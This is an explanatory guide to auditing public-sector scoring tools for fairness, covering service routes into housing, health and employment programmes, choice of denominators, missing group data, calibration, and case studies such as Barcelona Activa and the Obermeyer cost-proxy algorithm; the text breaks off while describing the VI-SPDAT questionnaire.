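# Auditing public-sector algorithms for fairness: unequal scores and unequal service

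## How a score becomes a decision about service

A fairness audit of a public-sector algorithm examines whether a government scoring tool, and the decisions staff make with its help, affect groups of people differently, such as Black and white applicants or men and women. Agencies use scores when they cannot meet the need for a service, such as supportive housing, or cannot look closely at every case, such as every report of child neglect. The auditor asks whether the groups receive different scores and whether they receive the service at different rates. The two answers can differ because the score is only one of many things that affect whether a person who needs help gets it.

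### Tools that advise and systems that decide

A decision-support tool is software or a scored questionnaire that gives staff a score or ranking, while a person or a rule makes the final decision. Suppose Ruth has lost her apartment and is sleeping in her car. She calls the county's housing line, a worker looks up her records, and software turns them into a score of 8 out of 10. The score affects her place in the queue, but whether she gets housing also depends on an eligibility rule and on a housing provider having a free place. If the software had used the same records to send Ruth a refusal without anyone looking at her case, that would have been an automated decision.

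*Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024) separates systems that sort people by fixed categories from systems that predict an event from past data. The first group includes New York City's housing assessment, which draws on healthcare use, psychiatric assessments and contacts with public services. The second includes a Los Angeles County model that estimates a child's risk of entering foster care. Either kind, however simple, can produce unequal scores and matter a great deal. Le and Espinoza report that when Nevada stopped allocating extra school aid by income and instead used a prediction of which students might fail to graduate, the number who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000.

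The distinction between advising and deciding is easier to define than to apply. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from Britain's data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Involvement is meaningful only if the person reviews the case before the decision takes effect, understands the system's outputs and limits, weighs the relevant data, and has the authority to change the result. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some people's cases will go through unchecked. A companion page, ICO's *What is ADM*, applies the test to medical triage. It treats a predicted risk level as a profile of the patient, and sorting patients by that level without meaningful human involvement as an automated decision.

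In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Union's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. According to the law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the referring court's account that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. By contrast, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision.

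An auditor therefore learns little from a tool's label, though an agency's legal duties may depend on it. Vendors have their own reasons for choosing a label. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a pattern in which vendors sell a tool on the promise of full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision. The auditor needs to know what staff do when the 8 appears on the screen.

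### From first contact to enrolment

The service route is the series of steps that takes a person from need to enrolment. In the United States, local homelessness systems that receive federal money run a shared intake process called coordinated entry. The Georgia Department of Community Affairs' *Coordinated Entry 101* lists its four functions as access, assessment, prioritization and referral. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes the route in more detail for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, and Ruth can follow that route.

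The person who needs help makes the first decision, because she has to contact the system. According to the Louisiana Housing Corporation, people reach such systems by calling a hotline, walking into an access point or meeting an outreach worker. Someone who does none of these will have no score, even if she is in desperate need.

Next, an intake worker asks where Ruth is living now, to establish whether she meets the programme's definition of homelessness. If the worker concludes that she does not, the process ends there for Ruth.

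Software then computes Ruth's score from records the county already holds, such as those of her earlier use of health, jail and homelessness services. If the records are too thin for the main tool, perhaps because she moved to the county last month, the worker uses a second way of scoring her, called a fallback assessment. In Allegheny this is a short set of interview questions, and the higher of the two scores counts. A worker's choice and Ruth's answers can therefore change the score, even though this step looks the most mechanical.

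The worker next applies an eligibility rule that officials wrote well before Ruth called. The programmes open to her depend on her score and on whether she has been homeless long enough to count as chronically homeless, has a disability, is a veteran, or is fleeing abuse. Ruth, with a score of 8, may have fewer options than a veteran with a 6.

If Ruth qualifies, a coordinator puts her on a waiting list. Staff try to update each person's case every 45 days. If they cannot reach Ruth, for example because her phone is dead, they remove her from the list even if her score is high, unless she is in a shelter or enrolled with a street outreach team.

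In the last steps, a housing provider that has a free place and enough staff to support another client asks the county for a referral from the list and enrols the person. Ruth can still say no, or may be in hospital or jail when the offer comes. Enrolment gives her access to a caseworker and help with housing, and Cheng and colleagues count a person as served at that point, whether or not she has moved into a home.

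Staff have more discretion in some services than in others. In Allegheny, strict eligibility rules limit how far a worker can change someone's place on the list, whereas Cheng and colleagues note that people who set bail or screen reports of child maltreatment have considerably more discretion. An auditor of a housing tool should therefore examine rules and lost contacts at least as closely as prejudice among caseworkers.

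### What the auditor measures

A score disparity is a difference in scores between groups. If 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B score above a cutoff, the disparity at that cutoff is 20 percentage points.

A service rate is the share of a stated group of people who receive the service:

service rate = people in the group who receive the service ÷ everyone in the group

A service rate means nothing without a stated denominator, which is the set of people the rate is calculated over. If 28 people from group A enrol, the rate is 28% when the denominator is the 100 people who were assessed, and 40% when it is only the 70 who were found eligible.

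A service-rate disparity is the difference between two groups' service rates. With rates of 28% for group A and 22% for group B, the disparity is 6 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.27.

The same-score service rate narrows the comparison to people of one group who have the same score:

same-score service rate = people in the group with score *s* who receive the service ÷ everyone in the group with score *s*

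A group's overall service rate is the average of its service rates at each score, weighted by how many of its members have that score. Two groups can therefore have different overall rates because their scores differ, because people with the same score are served at different rates, or both. The two differences can also cancel out, leaving the overall rates equal.

That gives four combinations. In the invented figures below, each group has 100 assessed people, scores are either high or low, and 10% of low scorers enrol in every case.

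| Scores | Service | High scorers (A, B) | High scorers who enrol (A, B) | Service rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 50, 50 | 40%, 40% | 25%, 25% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 60, 40 | 40%, 40% | 28%, 22% |
| Equal | Unequal | 50, 50 | 40%, 30% | 25%, 20% |
| Unequal | Equal | 60, 40 | 40%, 55% | 28%, 28% |

Equal scores lead to equal service when the steps after scoring affect both groups equally. Unequal scores lead to unequal service when staff and rules follow the scores closely, so that the gap in scores becomes a gap in enrolment. Equal scores lead to unequal service when a later step favours one group, such as an eligibility rule that more of its members can meet. Unequal scores lead to equal service when a later step happens to offset the gap, as it would if group B's high scorers included more veterans and the county reserved places for veterans.

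These patterns occur in practice. In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues found unequal scores and unequal service under an old questionnaire. Under the tool that replaced it, they found that scores were similar but the gap in service remained.

An audit that compares service rates among people with the same score can't replace one that compares each group's overall service rate, or vice versa. In the table's case where both scores and service are unequal, people with the same score are served at the same rate in both groups. An auditor who compared only those people would report no problem, even though group B gets less housing. In the case where scores are unequal but service is equal, an auditor who compared only the totals would miss that a high scorer in group A is less likely to get housing than a high scorer in group B.

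### When more service is not better

A higher service rate benefits a group when the service is help, as it has been so far. When the "service" is an investigation, the service rate is the share of people the agency investigates, and the same 28% and 22% mean that group A bears more of the intrusion.

Which error does more harm also depends on the service. If a housing tool gives a low score to someone in serious need, that person may lose the chance of a home; if it gives a high score to someone who could have managed, a scarce place goes to the wrong person. In a benefit-fraud check, a wrongly high score does the direct harm, by putting an honest claimant under suspicion. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point by comparing hiring with criminal justice. A résumé screen that wrongly rejects a candidate ends that person's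 chances, while one that wrongly passes a candidate gives the employer a little extra work. In criminal justice, a wrong "high risk" rating can keep a person locked up. No formula settles which error an auditor should worry about more, because that depends on what happens to people afterwards.

Some services are both an advantage and a burden. In Los Angeles County, neglect cases with a high predicted risk get a faster response and a more experienced caseworker, which Le and Espinoza count as support. This surely helps a child in danger, but a parent who has done nothing wrong may see it as a burden. A group with a low investigation rate may also include children who needed protection and didn't get it. In such a service, the auditor can report the gap between groups but should not call it an advantage or a burden without some evidence of what the investigations led to.

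### Three inquiries under one name

People use "audit" for at least three kinds of inquiry, and they can easily mistake a good result in one for a good result in another.

Before an agency uses a model, auditors can run it on past records to test whether it predicts about as well for one group as for another, or gives them similar scores. Allegheny County commissioned such a check of its housing models before deployment, and the reviewers found that the models operated consistently across racial groups. The check could not show how caseworkers would use the scores, because none had used them yet.

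An audit of decisions after deployment uses records of real cases, which show who received which score and who then enrolled. It can establish that a gap between groups exists and roughly where in the process it appears, but not that the tool caused it, since the gap may predate the tool.

That requires an evaluation of what the tool caused, which is by far the hardest of the three because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the agency had never adopted the tool. A simple comparison of the years before and after adoption can mislead if anything else changed at the same time. Cheng and colleagues studied a county that switched tools during the pandemic. They state that crediting the new tool with an effect requires assuming that nothing unmeasured both changed when the tool arrived and influenced the workers' decisions.

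Narayanan observes that bias audits mainly concern a tool's design and development, while protections such as explanation and appeal concern individual decisions made once the tool is in use.

### Where the whole-system argument comes from

Selbst and colleagues make the best-known case for looking beyond the model. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that it is a category error to ascribe them to a technical tool inside such a system. Researchers had been treating fairness as a property of a model's inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the Framing Trap, which they define as failing to model the entire system over which one means to enforce fairness.

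One example is a risk score that a judge sees before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The developer guarantees that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some figure if the court uses certain thresholds. But the judge follows the recommendation only some of the time, so the court isn't consistently applying those thresholds and the guarantee doesn't cover its decisions. If the tool recommends release for 70 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and the judge releases all 70 in one group, 56 of the 70 in the other and nobody else, the court's disparity is 14 percentage points even though the tool's is zero.

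After Kentucky introduced a risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, according to a study by Megan Stevenson that Narayanan quotes. Judges in mostly white rural counties had loosened their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, while within any one county the two groups saw similar increases in release. The study did not attribute the disparity to a score more biased than the judges' own discretion, and a check of the model alone would have missed the disparity.

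Narayanan takes the argument beyond disparities. Even if a tool for pretrial detention showed no racial disparity, one could still ask whether the state should lock people up for what they might do. Equal scores and equal service do not answer that question, and an audit of the two should not claim to. Narayanan still regards fairness measures as diagnostics that can alert people to a discriminatory system.

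Selbst and colleagues also concede that, in practice, nobody can model every person and institution around a tool, and that trying to would lose the benefits of abstraction. They settle for a boundary that includes at least one technical element and one social element, and for being clear about which parts of the system it covers. For a housing tool, that means including at least the score and how staff, rules and providers determine what follows from it.

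## Mapping the route into the service and choosing whom to count

The first task in an audit is to map the route people take into the service. At each step, the auditor notes who decides, what that person records, and who drops out of the data. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on bias in how models are built and used, calls such a map necessary, since nobody can measure the effect of a choice without knowing that someone made it.

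An official flow chart is only a starting point, because it shows what managers intended. Auditors can learn more by sitting with intake staff and following a few real cases, particularly ones that ended early. For example, if the intake worker had decided that Ruth was not homeless, she would not appear in a file of scored people.

Often no single file covers the whole route. *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data* (2025) reports that more than 24 agencies served homeless people in Calgary in 2024, often on incompatible computer systems, and that no common identifier followed a person from one agency to the next. To trace a route there, an auditor has to match names and birth dates. When a match fails, one person's intake and enrolment appear to belong to two different people, and the intake appears not to have led to enrolment. If clerks misspell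 one group's names more often, that group's service rate will look too low.

### Who drops out before there is a score

*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) gives a central call centre as an example of an entry point to a homelessness system. A call centre suits people who have a charged phone and can wait on hold. Cheng and colleagues note that in Allegheny County, field units of the county's Office of Community Services can also refer people. Anyone the field staff never meet, or meet but don't refer, still has to phone. In child protection, people outside the family do nearly all of this early sorting, because a case usually begins when a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports a family.

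Staff who handle people's first contact with a service also decide where to send them. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, runs information points for people looking for work. In early 2021 people reached them by phone, WhatsApp or email, according to the city council's press release *Barcelona Activa atén més de 100 persones al dia* (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2021). Of those who made contact, 60% were women and 80% were aged 25 to 54. Staff sent 29% of them to personal careers advice and only 6% to job offers. Some of the others may have reached a vacancy later, but an audit that starts with job candidates would miss most of this sorting.

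A language barrier can end a call before the caller is assessed. American communities track people who use homelessness services in a shared database, the Homeless Management Information System (HMIS), and the federal housing department, HUD, sets its data standards. HUD used to require many of the programmes it funds to record whether a person needed translation help, but it no longer does, according to the Regional Task Force on Homelessness's *2026 HMIS Data Standards Summary* (2025). King County in Washington State still collects the information under local rules, according to Bitfocus (2025), a software company that supports the database there. Elsewhere, an auditor may be unable to tell whether callers who needed an interpreter reached an assessment.

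Other people reach the assessment with almost nothing on file. Workers in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) said that free clinics and medical outreach teams do not keep track of patients' records, and that young adults and the newly homeless may have no records at all. One service provider wondered whether the housing tool's design amounted to "because you haven't been homeless long enough, you don't deserve housing". These are workers' expectations, not measurements, and an auditor can test them by counting the past records available to the tool for each group.

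Staff may also remove people from the waiting list after they have a score, as might happen to Ruth if staff could not reach her. Suppose 70 people in a group are eligible, 28 enrol, and staff remove 20 others after failed calls. The service rate is 40% if an auditor counts everyone who became eligible, but 56% (28 out of 50) if the auditor counts only the people who enrolled and those still on the list, because that leaves out the 20 who were removed. It is safer to request records for everyone who entered the system during a fixed period, whatever happened to them afterwards.

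### Five possible denominators

Each step on the map provides a possible denominator for the audit. In the invented example below, groups A and B each have 200 people in need, and 28 people from A and 16 from B enrol.

| People counted | Group A | Group B | A's service rate | B's service rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In need | 200 | 200 | 14% | 8% |
| Contacted the service | 140 | 112 | 20% | 14% |
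| Assessed | 100 | 80 | 28% | 20% |
| Eligible | 70 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Referred | 35 | 20 | 80% | 80% |

Groups A and B have the same service rate among eligible people, but among people in need, B's rate is little more than half of A's. Both statements are true, and an agency under criticism will prefer the first.

Counting everyone in need includes people who never called, so it is the only one of the five options that can show a failure of outreach. However, the number is always an estimate, and a gap at this level doesn't show where it arose. Counting everyone who made contact shows what happens from the first call onwards, but only if staff log the calls that lead to no further action, and many staff don't. Counting the people who were assessed suits a comparison of scores because everyone in the denominator has one, but it leaves out anyone the intake worker screened out.

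A rate among eligible people measures only what happens on the waiting list and afterwards. It leaves out the effect of the eligibility rule, which accounts for much of the gap in the example, where 70 of A's 100 assessed people pass the rule but only 40 of B's 80 do. A rate among referred people can show very little beyond whether providers turn one group away or whether one group more often refuses what it is offered.

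An auditor with counts at every step does not have to choose. The service rate among people in need is the product of the share who get through each step:

enrolled ÷ in need = (contacted ÷ in need) × (assessed ÷ contacted) × (eligible ÷ assessed) × (referred ÷ eligible) × (enrolled ÷ referred)

For group A that is 0.70 × 0.71 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 14%. For group B it is 0.56 × 0.71 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 8%. The gap comes from contact and eligibility, the only two terms that differ between the groups, so an auditor would focus on those steps. The choice of records also matters. In child protection, changing the dataset altered researchers' results.

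### When the record does not show the group

All of this assumes that the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. Leaving out people whose group is unknown can bias the rates unless the information is missing at random. It rarely is, because people who get further through the system fill in more forms and so are more likely to have their group recorded.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men are assessed and 20 of each receive the service, so the true rates are equal. Staff record the sex of everyone they serve and of all 80 men they don't serve, but of only 60 of the 80 women they don't serve. Women's service rate then appears to be 20 out of 80, or 25%, against 20% for men. The auditor can check how large the error might be by counting the 20 people of unknown sex first as women and then as men. If all are women, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1.0, and if all are men, it is 1.5.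 When the two extremes would lead to different conclusions, the missing data count as an audit finding.

Sometimes the agency has no group data, and European data protection law restricts collecting information such as ethnicity. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. The Dutch student finance agency scored students for the risk that they were wrongly receiving a grant for living away from their parents. The score depended on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The national statistics office supplied totals showing how many students in each combination of those three characteristics had a non-European migration background, so Holstege and colleagues could estimate the share in different clusters of students. In a cluster where the algorithm rated 50% of students high risk, an estimated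 41% had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% in a cluster where it rated 3% high risk.

Totals were enough to compare scores here because two students with the same three characteristics got the same score. Comparing investigation rates would require more than totals, since staff could investigate one of those students and not the other. Holstege and colleagues also left out 34,050 of the 248,649 students in the 2014 data because their risk category was "unknown", for example because the distance to their parents was unknown. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of scores, but an audit of investigations would have to include them, because the agency gave them low priority for checks and that is an outcome. Some may have had parents living abroad, so the excluded students could differ from the rest in the characteristic under study.

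Categories can change during the period an audit covers. HUD has replaced gender with sex in its data standards. According to Bitfocus, the new field became compulsory on 1 October 2025 for most new enrolments but not for those in coordinated entry, and HUD prohibits agencies from converting old gender entries into the new field. An American auditor whose data span that date has two measures that do not form a continuous series, and may have neither for new enrolments in coordinated entry.

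### The Barcelona Activa audit

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, traced nearly every step of the route through Barcelona Activa, a public service that matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The route has seven stages, none well documented.

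| Stage | Who decides | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer submits a vacancy | Employer | A set procedure for checking its requirements |
| 2. Agency assigns it to an analyst | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Analyst chooses filters and keywords | Analyst | A record of the keywords |
| 4. Analyst searches the platform | Analyst and TalentClue | A record of the filters, which can include sex and age; the platform's ranking method |
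| 5. Platform returns profiles | TalentClue | Any information on the candidates it left out |
| 6. Analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7. Employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on the outcome |

Comparing only registration and hiring would not have revealed a clear gap between women and men. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of hired ones, and the difference is not statistically significant. These figures are shares of a total, not service rates, but they imply that women's service rate was about 0.93 times men's, since (49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5) ≈ 0.93. The pattern is different at shortlisting, where the agency's own analysts decide.

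| Type of job | Women's shortlisting rate | Men's shortlisting rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs fall below 0.80, a common American benchmark for adverse impact in hiring. Women did about as well as men in the part-time and lowest-paid jobs but worse in the others. The gap was widest among people aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men's entries and 10.4% of women's. Women's entries were for vacancies with minimum salaries that averaged €1,147 less than men's, and a gap of this kind remained within 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

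Galdón-Clavell also found low rates for other groups, but with less confidence. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of entries from Spanish candidates, 5.80% from candidates from other EU countries and 6.48% from those from outside the EU. Galdón-Clavell had no data on language skills or on whether employers recognised foreign qualifications. The rate was 3.51% for non-binary candidates, against 11.89% for men, but the non-binary figure represents only 10 of 285 entries.

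The hiring figures are the weakest in the audit. Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect employers' decisions, and hires were probably rare, since analysts forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' entries to an employer. When hires are few, the lack of a statistically significant difference between women and men is poor evidence that they were hired equally often. If women did reach the shortlist less often but were hired about as often, shortlisted women must have got the job more often than shortlisted men.

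The gaps in shortlisting are harder to dismiss, but their cause is unknown. The data contain nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. TalentClue's matching method is secret, and nobody kept the analysts' search terms, so Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much of the gaps came from the platform, the analysts or the make-up of the candidate pool. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' own preferences as an explanation for the full-time gap because analysts do the matching. I don't think that reason is enough, since a chart in the same paper describes the vacancies as roles that candidates "applied to".

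About 24% of the entries have no gender recorded, which would leave about 378,000 of the 497,000, yet the paper reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women. Men's overall rate of 11.89% is also higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, which can only happen if the salary figures cover just some of the entries. The ratios may still be sound, but an outsider cannot tell which entries were used to calculate them.

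The entries are also pairings rather than people. Barcelona Activa (2019) counted 24,961 users of its employment services in 2018. Even if that many new people came every year and all of them became candidates, they would have about four entries each on average. Suppose every man has two entries and every woman four, and each person reaches one shortlist. The shortlisting rate per entry is then 50% for men and 25% for women, although everyone has done equally well. Repeated entries also make the results of significance tests look stronger than they are, because the tests treat each entry as independent.

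The result also depends on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from roughly 18% to 9%. Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether the gap shrank because the service had become fairer or only because it had become more crowded.

### Checking coverage against outside figures

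None of these rates covers people who never entered the data. To look for them, the auditor compares each group's share of the records with its share of an outside population:

coverage ratio = group's share of the records ÷ group's share of the outside population

A ratio well below 1 suggests that the service is missing part of the group, but the ratio depends heavily on the population chosen for comparison. Galdón-Clavell used Barcelona's labour force, which is 47.6% women. Women make up 51.5% of the records, so their coverage ratio is 1.08. *Característiques de l'atur registrat a l'AMB* (Ruiz i Almar, Serrano i Martí and Marco i Garcia, 2022) reports that women were 56% of the people registered as unemployed in the city in September 2022, which lowers the ratio to 0.93. *Barcelona Activa helps over 36,000 people in the first half of 2021* (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2021) reports that women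 were 59% of the people Barcelona Activa helped in that period, which lowers it to 0.87. The unemployed are surely a better comparison than the labour force for a service that finds people work, because most of the labour force already has a job. By that standard, the data contain slightly too few women.

The data contain practically nobody aged 55 or over, so this group is underrepresented whichever population is used for comparison. It made up 15.6% of the labour force in Galdón-Clavell's benchmark, between 9% and 13% of the unemployed in the 2021 labour force survey (figures from Ajuntament de Barcelona), and 33% of the registered unemployed in September 2022.

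Galdón-Clavell treats the absence of candidates over 55 as structural exclusion, but allows that the dataset may have an age cut-off or that someone may have deleted the older candidates while cleaning it. A data artefact seems likelier. Thousands of separate decisions by analysts and employers would still leave a few older candidates, and the city's employment strategy, as Barcelona Activa describes it, prioritises long-term unemployed people over 45. Either way, the audit cannot establish how the service treats anyone over 55.

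Homelessness is harder to check because no register lists everyone who sleeps outside. *Network Sampling Methods for Estimating Social Networks, Population Percentages, and Totals* (2023) describes how researchers in Nashville surveyed homeless people over a year and used the results alongside HMIS data to estimate the unsheltered population. The auditor should include the margin of error of such an estimate in any service rate that uses it.

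### The records to request

American homelessness systems already have fields for much of what an auditor needs. *HMIS Data Dictionary 2024* has separate entries for a person's living situation, the date of engagement, the coordinated-entry assessment and later events such as referrals. One particularly useful event, listed in 211OC's *Coordinated Entry Events*, guidance for Orange County, California, marks eligible people whom staff could not refer because nothing was available or their priority was too low. However, staff record these events only for the head of household, according to 211OC's *2021 Data Standards Updates*, so referral rates will leave out a partner or child from another group.

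In any service, an auditor should ask for at least the following, for everyone who made contact during a fixed period:

- an identifier that follows each person through every step, and a separate one for the household or vacancy
- every contact, including those that ended before an assessment, with the date, the channel, who referred the person and any need for an interpreter
- group characteristics, with the date of recording and a clear difference between "unknown", "declined to answer" and "not asked"
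- every assessment, with the score, the version of the tool, whether it was the main or the fallback assessment, and whether it took place by phone or in person
- each eligibility decision and the rule behind it
- the dates on which people joined and left the waiting list, with attempts to reach them and reasons for removal
- referrals, offers, refusals and enrolments, and who refused
- a code for the member of staff at each step, with any override and, for a search platform, the filters, the keywords and the candidates left out
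- the vendor's documentation and test results, which Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies demand before they buy
- a log of how anyone cleaned the data, with the number of records before and after each deletion

The last item takes almost no effort to keep, and in Barcelona it could have shown whether the people over 55 were missing from the service or only from the file.

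## Comparing the scores and checking what they measure

With the records, an auditor can turn to the first question, whether the groups receive different scores. Comparing average scores is a natural place to start, but averages can hide a large disparity.

### Averages and cutoffs

Suppose ten people in each of two groups have these invented scores:

- Group A: 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8
- Group B: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9

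Both groups have an average score of 5, but group A's scores cluster in the middle and group B's are mostly near the two ends. The share of each group at or above a cutoff therefore depends heavily on where the cutoff is set.

| Cutoff | Group A at or above it | Group B at or above it | Disparity (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 60% | +30 points |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
| 7 | 20% | 50% | −30 points |
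| 8 | 10% | 40% | −30 points |

When scores are whole numbers from 0 upwards, a group's average equals the share of its members scoring at least 1, plus the share scoring at least 2, and so on up to the top score. The difference between two groups' averages is therefore the sum of the disparities in these shares at every cutoff. Here group A's larger shares at the low cutoffs exactly offset group B's larger shares at the high ones, so the averages are equal.

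So the auditor should show the full distribution of scores for each group and then find the cutoff that decides who gets help, which may not be the one in the policy manual. If the agency has five places for these 20 people and gives them to the highest scorers, the actual cutoff is 8 and group B gets four of the five. If it has 12 places for the same people, scored by the same tool, the actual cutoff is 5 and group A gets seven of the 12.

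Chance also produces gaps, especially in small groups. The standard error of a disparity, which measures how much it would typically vary by luck, is

√[*p*A(1 − *p*A) ÷ *n*A + *p*B(1 − *p*B) ÷ *n*B]

where *p* is each group's share above the cutoff and *n* is the number of people in it. For the gap at 8 this comes to 18 points, so a disparity of 30 points among 20 people could easily be luck. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be 1.8 points and luck would be a poor explanation.

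### Calibration and what it misses

Equal scores do not show that two groups have equal need. A tool that assigned scores at random would give large groups nearly identical distributions, even if one group were much sicker than the other. The auditor has to compare scores with what happened to people afterwards to find out whether a score means the same thing in each group.

The usual test is calibration. A tool is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score go on to have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to:

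outcome rate in group A at score *s* = outcome rate in group B at score *s*, for every *s*

If 30% of group A's members with a score of 8 end up in hospital within a year, and 45% of group B's members with the same score do, the tool has understated the risk to group B and should have ranked those people higher.

The test is only as good as the record of the outcome. Agencies rarely record need itself, so tools predict a proxy outcome, such as a hospital stay or an arrest, and auditors often check the tool against the same proxy. If nobody has a record without being in need, then

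recorded outcome rate = rate of need × share of people in need who have a record

Two groups can match on the left-hand side while differing on both terms on the right, as in this invented case:

| 100 people with a score of 8 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In serious need | 40 | 60 |
| Share of those who reach a hospital | 75% | 50% |
| Hospital records | 30 | 30 |

An auditor with only the hospital records would find perfect calibration, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Kusner and Loftus, in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020), explain that many causal accounts can fit one dataset, so the auditor needs evidence from outside it to choose between them. Here, that evidence would be a second measure of need that depends less on access to hospital care.

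### When cost stood in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) had such a second measure. It studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to pick patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

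An auditor comparing average scores would have seen nothing wrong, because the mean percentile was 52 for Black patients and 50 for White patients. The scores also looked well calibrated against cost. Later costs at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059.

According to their medical records, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

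Both results can hold because the hospital's Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill the Black patients were. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Less of the money spent on them went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that insured patients may still struggle to find transport or time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors also reduce the care Black patients receive.

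The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. Whenever a White patient above the cutoff was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Those figures are shares of the selected group, so they do not mean that 46.5% of Black patients would have received help. The simulation also used each patient's actual illnesses, which no algorithm knows in advance. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that a closer measure of need would have produced the whole increase, but the original paper does not support that. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, the model that predicted cost selected a group that was 14.1% Black. The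 model that predicted chronic conditions raised that share to 26.7%, still well short of 46.5%.

The case for using cost is that insurers record it reliably, the industry commonly predicts it, and one aim of the programme was to save money. The patients the new cost model placed in the top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by the chronic-conditions model. But such programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care. If the purpose is to help the sickest people, total cost is a poor target, however well a model predicts it. Ragnedda and Ruiu reasonably ask auditors to name the proxy and explain why it represents the goal.

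Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and the difference could be due to chance.

### How an interview becomes a number

The health algorithm used insurance claims, whereas homelessness services in the United States have long relied on what people tell an interviewer. The Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) is a questionnaire that two consultancies, OrgCode and Community Solutions, released in 2013. By 2015, more than a quarter of the country's roughly 400 local homelessness systems used it, according to *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023). This is the final report of a three-year study of the tool in Los Angeles by researchers mostly from two local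 universities.

The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System*, the method paper for the news outlet's 2023 investigation, describes the scoring. A case manager reads out questions about housing history, risks, daily life and health. The answers feed into 16 components, each worth 0 or 1, and adults aged 60 or over get one more point, so the total runs from 0 to 17. A higher score means greater vulnerability. *Scoping review of the characteristics assessed by vulnerability indices applied to people experiencing homelessness* describes a version with a maximum of 20, so an auditor should check which version staff used before pooling scores.

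The scoring discards a lot of information. A person gets one point for being attacked while homeless or for threatening to harm themselves or someone else, and only one point if both happened. Some questions count events over six months, and four ambulance trips add a point while three add none.

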